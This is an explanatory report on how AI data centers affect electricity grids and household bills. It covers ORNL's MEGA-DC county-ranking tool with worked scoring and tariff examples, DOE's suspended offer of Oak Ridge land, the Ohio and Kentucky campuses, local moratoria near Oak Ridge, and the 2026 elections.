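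In August, the energy economist Severin Borenstein called the queue of interconnection requests an unreliable measure of demand, but the likely shortage is still more than the grid can handle, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated* (2026).

#### What operators disclose

Analysts have to guess because data center operators publish too little data, as Eric Masanet testified to the House in February. Only three large operators publish figures for individual sites, according to UC Santa Barbara's Bren School. Apple reports electricity use, Meta electricity use and water withdrawals, and Google water withdrawals and consumption. Most others publish only company or regional totals, and some publish nothing. The figures usually appear in annual reports, months after the year they cover.

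New projects are even harder to study, because developers, utilities and local governments often sign nondisclosure agreements. A county may therefore have to vote on a data center before residents can find out how much power or water it will use.

Masanet proposed that federal statisticians collect the data and publish it in anonymous form, as they already do for manufacturing and other sectors. Many American operators already know how to report detailed figures because EU rules require it for their European sites. Masanet also pointed to the cement industry, which shares data through a program that protects trade secrets. Companies can reasonably worry that rivals would infer their computing capacity from a site's power use, but anonymous regional totals would mostly address this concern. Those totals would be less useful to a county with only one large data center.

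On June 25, the House science committee voted 34–1 for a bill to standardize how the government studies data centers' energy and water use, according to Davidson (2026), *House committee advances data center study bill*.

### How MEGA-DC compares places

MEGA-DC (Modeling Energy Growth Associated with Data Centers) is a DOE-funded tool that state officials can use to assess which counties could host a data center and how it would affect local bills. According to *Data Centers and Utilities*, a T&D World article on ORNL's research, the tool combines federal energy statistics, utilities' financial filings, census data on income, electricity rates, forecasts of data center growth and models of grid capacity.

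Carvalhaes (2025), in *NASEO Powering Up Data Centers Webinar*, groups the criteria under three headings:

- **Land and workers:** buildable land, environmental hazards and the local workforce.
- **Infrastructure:** power supply and reliability, network connections, water, and fuel for backup generators.
- **Regulation:** the regulatory environment and prices.

Four measures matter most for the effect on the existing community.

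Affordability compares a household's costs with its income. ORNL builds on DOE's measure of energy burden, the percentage of income that goes to energy, and treats more than 6% as high. A household that earns $40,000 and spends $2,200 on energy has a burden of 5.5%. If its bills rise by 10%, the burden passes 6%, but if a data center also raises its income by 5%, the burden is only about 5.8%. ORNL calls this comparison "pain vs gain". A county average can hide the difference between an electrician who gains work and a retiree whose bill rises, so ORNL also models smaller census areas and different income groups.

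*Modeling Energy Growth Associated with Data Center (MEGA-DC)* (Iyer and Chinthavali, 2025) lists existing ORNL models that estimate the cost of making the grid more resilient in each of more than 3,100 counties. The resilience analysis uses more than ten years of power outage records.

Water supply limits the choice of cooling system. A substation's spare capacity, or headroom, is the load it can safely carry minus its present peak load. A 300 MW substation with a 240 MW peak has 60 MW of headroom, enough for a small data center but not for a large AI campus.

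The tool also simulates the new load on the grid and estimates how prices and power reserves would change. ORNL uses Frontier as its baseline data center. In a year of records, Frontier drew less than 10 MW 35.4% of the time, 10 to 20 MW 63.3% of the time, and more than 20 MW 1.3% of the time. A commercial site that trains AI models for weeks would probably stay much closer to its maximum power draw, so a profile scaled up from Frontier could understate its energy use. ORNL has also created synthetic profiles for other kinds of data center, which should help if it checks them against real sites.

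### Combining the scores

Carvalhaes names two methods for comparing counties on several criteria at once. Pareto optimization removes a county if another is at least as good on everything and better on something. Scalarization turns all the criteria into one number, most simply by giving each a weight and adding them up:

$$S = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + w_3 s_3 + w_4 s_4$$

The weights, w, add up to 100%, and each s is a score on a common scale. Take three invented counties, with invented scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better:

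| Criterion | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordability | 90 | 40 | 65 |
| Grid resilience | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Water | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Spare substation capacity | 30 | 95 | 60 |

Pareto optimization keeps all three, since each is best at something. The weights then decide the winner:

| Weights | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% for each criterion | 60.0 | 61.3 | 66.3 | Cedar |
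| Affordability 50%, resilience 20%, water 20%, substation 10% | 72.0 | 51.5 | 66.5 | Alder |
| Affordability 10%, resilience 20%, water 20%, substation 50% | 48.0 | 73.5 | 64.5 | Birch |

Using the same data, an official who cares most about household bills would pick Alder, and one who wants a quick connection would pick Birch. Cedar never scores below 64, so it may be the best choice when officials can't agree on the weights.

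A weighted sum can also hide a weakness that rules a site out. Alder ranks first on household bills, but its substation score of 30 might mean that no large data center could connect there for years, however much water is available. A sensible user would set a minimum score for each criterion before applying the weights. With a minimum of 40, Alder is excluded and Cedar ranks first under the weights that favor affordability.

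ORNL lets users choose which factors matter to them, which is better than building one set of political priorities into the software. Because users make that choice, the public can learn little from a MEGA-DC ranking unless the state publishes the weights with it.

### What officials see, and what others cannot

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Data Center Affordability & Feasibility with MEGA-DC* describes a web platform where a state official can log in, set up a scenario and get a list of candidate counties. The official can then look at each county's affordability, outage risk, water and substation headroom, and compare scenarios. The affordability toolkit is still in beta. The public part of the site does not yet include the model's assumptions or how often ORNL updates the data.

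ORNL has deployed the platform in ten states. In its article for T&D World, it does not name them or describe any decision a state made with the tool. ORNL plans to validate the results with its own experts on each state, an outside advisory board and other data sources. Reviewers can catch an absurd result, such as a top score for a county with no transmission line, but they can't show whether the predicted changes in bills are right. To test those predictions, ORNL could run the model on data from 2018 and compare its predictions for counties that later gained large data centers with the actual rates there. It has not published such a test.

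Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *MEGA-DC Terms of Use* limits access to federal employees, their contractors and state agencies that ORNL has authorized, and restricts the information to official use. The terms do not list utilities, although ORNL describes regulated utilities as users. Users must agree that ORNL is not responsible for their decisions. Some of the data on power infrastructure is sensitive, which justifies part of the secrecy, but a county commissioner or a resident who opposes a project cannot check the score that helped bring it there.

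#### The economic estimates

ORNL estimates that a hypothetical $1 billion data center investment would generate 3,000 to 5,000 jobs, add $450 million to $800 million to the state's economy, and bring in more than $100 million a year in taxes. ORNL calls the work preliminary, and the figures warrant caution.

These estimates come from an input-output model, which follows spending from one industry to the next using fixed proportions. ORNL assumes that 68% of the investment goes to computing equipment, 20% to construction and 12% to operations. Most counties make no servers, so much of the 68% leaves the county immediately. The model also assumes that enough workers and materials are available at current prices, but a real project may take electricians away from other building sites. Many of the jobs would end when construction is finished.

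The tax figure looks especially high. It equals 10% of the whole investment every year, and many states attract data centers by waiving taxes on their equipment. ORNL is developing a more detailed model in which prices and wages can change.

### How a large customer changes other people's bills

Much of a utility's cost is fixed. It has to pay for its lines, substations and power plants however much electricity it sells, and it recovers that money through its rates. A new customer helps the others if it brings in more money than it costs to serve. With one rate for everybody, the average fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls when

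$$\frac{\Delta F}{\Delta Q} < \frac{F}{Q}$$

where F is the fixed cost per year, Q is annual sales, and ΔF and ΔQ are what the new customer adds to each.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh a year. A new data center uses another 2 TWh a year, an average of about 230 MW. A typical home uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year.

| Situation | Fixed costs per year | Sales | Fixed cost per kWh | Change in a home's yearly bill |
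|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $1.00 billion | 10 TWh | 10.0 cents | – |
| It mostly uses spare capacity | $1.05 billion | 12 TWh | 8.75 cents | $131 lower |
| It needs new plants and lines | $1.40 billion | 12 TWh | 11.7 cents | $175 higher |
| The utility builds for it, but it closes or never opens | $1.40 billion | 10 TWh | 14.0 cents | $420 higher |

The break-even point is $200 million a year in new fixed costs. Duplicate requests matter so much because an unneeded plant costs other customers more than a needed one, as the last row shows.

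Prices can also rise without any local construction. If demand grows faster than supply in PJM's auctions, the price rises for everyone who has to buy, including utilities with no data centers. According to EconoTimes (2026), the auction for 2028/29 fell 6,831 MW short of PJM's reliability requirement, a slightly larger shortfall than the year before.

#### The evidence so far

Recent rate increases came mainly from replacing and maintaining an aging grid, not from data centers, according to a study by Lawrence Berkeley and the consulting firm Brattle, as reported by T&D World. EPRI's *Powering Data Centers* (2024) likewise found almost no effect on wholesale generation prices, even with fast growth. But EPRI's model assumed that developers could build the necessary plants, and it left out the local lines and substations that large sites need. Waits for turbines and transformers have grown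 since then, so the assumption about new plants looks weaker.

Cost forecasts are more worrying. Clemmer and colleagues attribute $886 billion to $978 billion of US wholesale electricity costs between 2026 and 2050 to data centers, about 18% of the total. They assumed that companies would build half of their announced capacity. Data centers will cover much of this cost through their own bills. How much is left for other customers depends on the rates that regulators set.

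The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's official consumer advocate, thinks the danger is immediate. Its 2025 letter to PJM's board, *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast*, warned of "extraordinary risks to existing customers" from a data center "land rush".

These findings can all be true. The Berkeley and Brattle result describes years when data centers were a small share of demand and many grids had spare capacity. It is weak evidence about a region where they could soon use half the electricity. Spare capacity makes new customers cheap to serve, but it runs out as data centers are added, so later ones may raise a county's bills even if the first lowered them.

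### Making data centers pay their share

A separate tariff for very large customers is the most direct remedy. In the example, the utility could charge the data center the full $400 million a year that it adds to fixed costs, or 20 cents a kilowatt-hour. Other customers would keep paying 10 cents. It is hard to decide which costs the data center caused, though, because a new line usually serves other customers too.

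A tariff based on electricity use doesn't protect other customers if the data center leaves, but minimum payments reduce this risk. If the data center had to pay at least 85% of its expected charge, it would owe $340 million even if it used no electricity. The other customers would have to cover $60 million instead of $400 million, and the typical home would pay $63 more a year instead of $420. The contract also has to last long enough, because a 10-year commitment leaves other customers exposed for most of the life of a 40-year power line.

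Ohio, Washington and Indiana have begun trying such measures, including minimum purchases, according to T&D World's *Turning Data Centers Into Grid Assets* (2025). Utilities in eight of the ten largest data center hotspots have been changing their prices. Many also ask for larger upfront payments and collateral, which protect other customers. These requirements also improve forecasts, because few developers will put down a large deposit in three places for one project.

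Leading technology companies promised in February 2026 to pay a larger share of energy and grid costs. The pledge is voluntary, which Harvard's Belfer Center cautions may limit compliance. Tariffs are a safer protection because a utility can enforce them.

Data centers can also generate their own power, and ORNL says about 30% of new projects are considering on-site generation or storage. Its researchers have been inconsistent about the effect on bills. In their 2025 slides, they warned that off-grid and backup-only arrangements shift upgrade costs to other customers, but in a later article they stressed that on-site power could lower those customers' costs. The effect depends on the grid connection. A site that generates its own power but keeps a full-size connection for emergencies buys little electricity and still needs the lines. If the utility charges only for energy, other customers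 pay for those lines. A charge for reserved capacity, in dollars per megawatt, would solve most of the problem.

Flexible operation can reduce the total cost to be divided. EPRI estimated in 2024 that shifting demand to other hours would lower the average cost of supplying data centers by $4 to $7 per megawatt-hour. For the 2 TWh site in the example, that would be $8 million to $14 million a year.

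Paige Lambermont of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market policy group, told the February hearing that governments should make permitting easier and remove obstacles to new solutions, FedScoop reported. Faster permits would help projects with finished designs awaiting approval, but would do less for those waiting for a transformer. More supply would lower auction prices for everyone. Faster permits would not settle who pays for a plant if the data center it was meant for never arrives, so states that speed up construction have more reason to require minimum payments before building starts.

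## Private data centers on federal land at Oak Ridge

While ORNL was helping states compare sites for data centers, DOE was offering companies land on the Oak Ridge Reservation, the federal land that includes the laboratory. At the institute's launch in February 2026, ORNL said DOE had selected the reservation for large AI data centers and energy projects. That selection has not led to a lease. By August, DOE was turning down applicants and concentrating on much larger projects in Ohio and Kentucky.

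### The offer and its suspension

In April 2025, the Department of Energy (DOE) asked for ideas on how companies could use 16 of its sites for data centers and power plants. Energy Secretary Chris Wright announced DOE's choice of four sites on July 24, according to DOE's *NNSA Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025). They were Oak Ridge, Idaho National Laboratory, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina and a former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky. Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025) reported that DOE picked the first three partly because they had room for power generation as well as data centers.

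The Department of Energy (DOE) invited proposals for Oak Ridge on September 30, held an online briefing for companies on October 15 and set a deadline of December 1. Under the terms in DOE's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025), a company would lease the land for many years, build and run the data center at its own expense, and eventually dismantle it. It would also have to arrange its own connection with a utility. DOE planned to judge the proposals on their technology, finances and plans for obtaining permits.

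The offer covered two parcels, which Pounds describes in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. One was 95 acres just west of ORNL, where Bethel Valley Road meets Highway 95. The other was 150 acres at the East Tennessee Technology Park, on and around the site of K-25, a plant that enriched uranium for atomic bombs. The Manhattan Project National Historical Park includes 83 of those acres.

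Companies applied, but in late August 2026 DOE spokesman Ben Williams told Pounds that the department was turning the proposals down for now to focus its resources on completing leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth, another former enrichment plant, near Piketon, Ohio. Williams gave no other reason and said DOE "has not yet decided on future missions for Oak Ridge".

Size may have been one factor. The developer of the Ohio project, SB Energy, applied for a permit to put 10 gigawatts (GW) of data centers, along with gas power plants, on about 1,016 acres of private land, or roughly 10 megawatts an acre. At that density, the two Oak Ridge parcels could hold about 2.4 GW, or 1.6 GW without the land in the historical park. That is enough for a very large data center but not for a project the size of the one in Ohio.

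DOE has also transferred more than 2,500 acres of vacant federal land at Oak Ridge for redevelopment, and businesses on that land have announced about $10 billion of investment, according to the Department of Energy's *Reuse of Wartime Lands in Volunteer State Launches Nation’s Next American Energy* (2026). Many are nuclear companies, including Orano, which plans a uranium enrichment facility, and Kairos Power, which is building reactors.

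By late October, promised nuclear investment in Oak Ridge had reached $15 billion and was expected to bring 10,000 jobs (WIVK, *Oak Ridge Showcases $15 Billion Nuclear Expansion Expected to Bring 10,000 Jobs*, 2026). DOE expects the $100 billion Paducah data center to create about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones (*Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026). The nuclear forecast therefore works out to nearly eight times as many jobs per dollar. Both forecasts come from promoters, but the gap is plausible because much of a data center's cost is for chips made elsewhere.

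DOE does not appear to have reopened the Oak Ridge offer since August. In mid-October, Assistant Energy Secretary Tim Walsh was in Cincinnati to promote the Ohio project, as Steffen (2026) reported in *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*.

### Why the institute is a separate matter

Different offices run the institute and the site selection, although ORNL mentioned the selection in its description of the institute. The institute belongs to the laboratory, which a contractor manages. DOE's Oak Ridge National Laboratory Site Office, a government office that is not part of the laboratory, issued the request for proposals together with the local branch of DOE's cleanup program.

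The institute and the leasing plan also differ in purpose and funding. The institute does research, and ORNL has published no budget for it. The leasing plan was a property deal in which the tenant would pay for everything. DOE's decision to turn down the proposals therefore takes no known money, staff or equipment from the institute. The testbeds ORNL named at the launch, including its campus microgrid, do not depend on having a commercial data center nearby.

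The institute does lose an opportunity to study a larger data center. Its main weakness is scale, because Frontier draws at most about 28 MW and Lux probably about 6 MW. With a commercial site of several hundred megawatts next door, engineers could have measured how AI training affects the voltage on nearby lines and tested their load models against real faults.

It is uncertain how much of this the institute would have obtained. DOE's Darío Gil described the leases as "a potential chance" for companies to partner with the national laboratories. DOE's announcement did not require tenants to share measurements, and an AI company might have refused to share them for commercial reasons. Waste heat from a neighboring data center would have added little, because Frontier already gives off far more heat than nearby buildings can use.

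ORNL could get similar data from Ohio or Kentucky, where DOE also owns land. DOE can most easily require a tenant to share data before signing the lease, and in August it was still negotiating both leases. Even anonymous recordings of voltage and power during faults would help, and would reveal less about the tenant's business than a continuous record of its electricity use.

### Portsmouth and Paducah

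Portsmouth was not among the four sites that DOE chose in 2025. The Trump administration announced the project in February 2026 as part of a trade deal with Japan, according to *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026). SB Energy is a subsidiary of the Japanese company SoftBank.

| | Oak Ridge | Paducah | Portsmouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the four sites chosen in July 2025? | Yes | Yes | No |
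| Developer | None | Brookfield | SB Energy |
| Planned size of data centers | – | 1.8 GW | 10 GW |
| Planned gas power | – | 2 GW | More than 9 GW |
| Schedule | – | Complete in 2031 | First 800 MW in 2028, the rest through 2032 |
| Permanent jobs promised | – | 600 | 2,500 |

*OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to lease about 8 GW of the Ohio campus for 20 years. *NVIDIA backs Ohio AI campus for OpenAI at PORTS-Pike* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that NVIDIA is backing part of the lease and power commitments for an initial 4.25 GW and may extend its support to the other 3.75 GW.

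The campus's initial 4.25 GW is about 150 times Frontier's highest power use and roughly 700 times Lux's. A 1% change in the campus's demand would be 42.5 MW, more than Frontier and Lux together use at full power. If all 4.25 GW switched to backup power at once, the grid would lose more load than it did in either of the Virginia disturbances, in July 2024 and July 2026. Mitchell reports that each generation of equipment at the campus could include about 1.5 million NVIDIA GPUs, compared with about 4,000 AMD GPUs in Lux.

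A cold plate or converter tested at Oak Ridge could still work in a large data center in Ohio, because a large data center uses many copies of the same parts. But Lux is too small to show how a data center of that size would affect the power plants next to it.

The Ohio campus is still mostly at the planning stage. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Route 23, Ohio*, reported in late November that satellite images showed cleared land near the first two building sites but no foundations. It also found that SB Energy's latest filing describes the gas plants as "not yet financed or constructed". The first 800 MW will rely mainly on the existing grid, so the campus could open without those plants but could not get near its full size.

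Paducah's plan is smaller and has a more balanced power supply. NextEra Energy is to build the gas plant and 2.6 GW of batteries and send surplus electricity to the regional grid, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). State regulators must still approve the power agreement. In July, DOE picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River for a data center with its own power plant.

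### The case for federal land

Supporters argue that these sites suit data centers because they have housed heavy industry. Enrichment plants needed a lot of electricity, and the transmission lines built for them remain. SB Energy said in a filing that its lines have spare capacity partly because the old plant closed, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Williams listed transmission, water, land and transport routes among the advantages of Oak Ridge, Portsmouth and Paducah.

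Reusing an industrial site also spares farmland, and neighbors are less likely to see a data center there as an intrusion. The administration argues that national security requires the country to build quickly to stay ahead of China in AI. Wright has promised thousands of jobs and tens of billions of dollars for rural western Kentucky.

The Ohio project has already weakened the argument about reusing land, though the argument is strong in principle. SB Energy has options to buy the roughly 1,000 acres of private land in its permit application, most of it farmland. The company told Forster in June that it would build on both federal and private land but had not decided how much would go on each. Cleanup of radioactive and other contamination at the old plant will continue into the next decade, which may limit how much of the site is ready for building. At Paducah, DOE expects the cleanup to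 last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion.

Local governments collect no property tax from developers on federal land, but they can negotiate other payments. In a draft agreement published for comment on November 18, Pike County (2026) proposes that SB Energy pay $1.5 billion over about 15 years in return for a full exemption from property tax on its buildings. The county would receive $120 million by 2029 regardless of construction, then about $5.4 million a year for each working building. With 10 buildings instead of the planned 17, the total would fall to about $930 million.

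Opponents in Ohio also worry about higher electricity bills, water use, pollution from backup generators and the effect of huge buildings on rural communities. OpenAI has promised that SB Energy will pay for all grid upgrades and that the cooling system will recirculate its water. OpenAI also plans to publish an annual report on the project's water and energy use. If the report includes figures for the site itself, residents can check some of these promises.

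### Local moratoria around Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge lies in two counties, Anderson and Roane, and both moved against data centers in the summer of 2026.

Anderson County commissioners voted unanimously in June for a two-year moratorium on data centers, cryptocurrency mines and large battery facilities. A standing-room-only crowd came to the courthouse, according to The Courier News' *No data centers, crypto, batteries for two years* (2026). Residents and commissioners raised concerns about noise, water and emergency response. Commissioner Sabra Beauchamp asked how the grid could support data centers when it already had rolling blackouts on Christmas Day.

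The vote did not stop any known project because the county had no pending applications. Officials did not think they could legally ban such facilities permanently. They wanted time to write rules, even though the planning commission had already drafted some that would have confined the facilities to industrial zones.

Roane County commissioners voted on July 13 to ask for a two-year pause on data centers, up from an initial proposal of 180 days, WIVK reported in *Roane County Commission Seeks Two-Year Pause on Data Centers* (2026). Commissioner Brad Goss, drawing on his firefighting experience, called the buildings "a monster to deal with" in an emergency. The Roane County Planning Commission (2026) put the request on its agenda two days later. By late August, Pounds reported that moratoria were going into effect in both counties.

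Neither moratorium applies in the city of Oak Ridge, which has its own planning and zoning rules. Anderson County's draft rules, for example, covered only land outside the county's cities. To stop a data center on private land in Oak Ridge, residents would have to persuade the city council.

A city moratorium might not stop a private data center on DOE land. Local zoning generally does not bind the federal government on its own property, although lawyers can dispute how far that protection extends to a private tenant. The administration is using federal land partly to overcome local opposition, according to SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). Residents therefore have good reason to demand a say before DOE signs a lease, while they can still influence its terms.

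The two counties' moratoria could also delay large batteries, which would reduce the strain data centers put on the grid. Separate safety rules for batteries would address their fire risk without delaying every project for two years.

Neighboring Knoxville adopted a shorter pause, a one-year moratorium on large data centers, on July 7, according to the City of Knoxville's *City Council Approves North Waterfront Plan, Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an environmental group based there, wants an 18-month national moratorium so that governments can first set rules on pollution, costs and disclosure.

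### The November 2026 elections

Data centers became a national election issue in the November 2026 midterms. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called them a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and 87% called them a factor of some kind (DCD, *NBC exit poll*). Democrats were especially likely to do so. DCD's *Anti-data center candidates claim victory across the US in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) reports that candidates who opposed data centers won across the country and links the issue to big Democratic gains.

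The poll is good evidence that voters cared about data centers but weaker evidence that the issue decided races. Voters who named data centers as a factor may have chosen the same party anyway, and some of them may support data centers.

DOE turned down the Oak Ridge proposals more than two months before the elections, so the elections cannot explain the decision. Local opposition is not a convincing explanation either, since DOE went ahead in Ohio despite similar complaints. The election results could still make it harder to revive the Oak Ridge offer, particularly if the new Congress takes an interest in how DOE leases its land.
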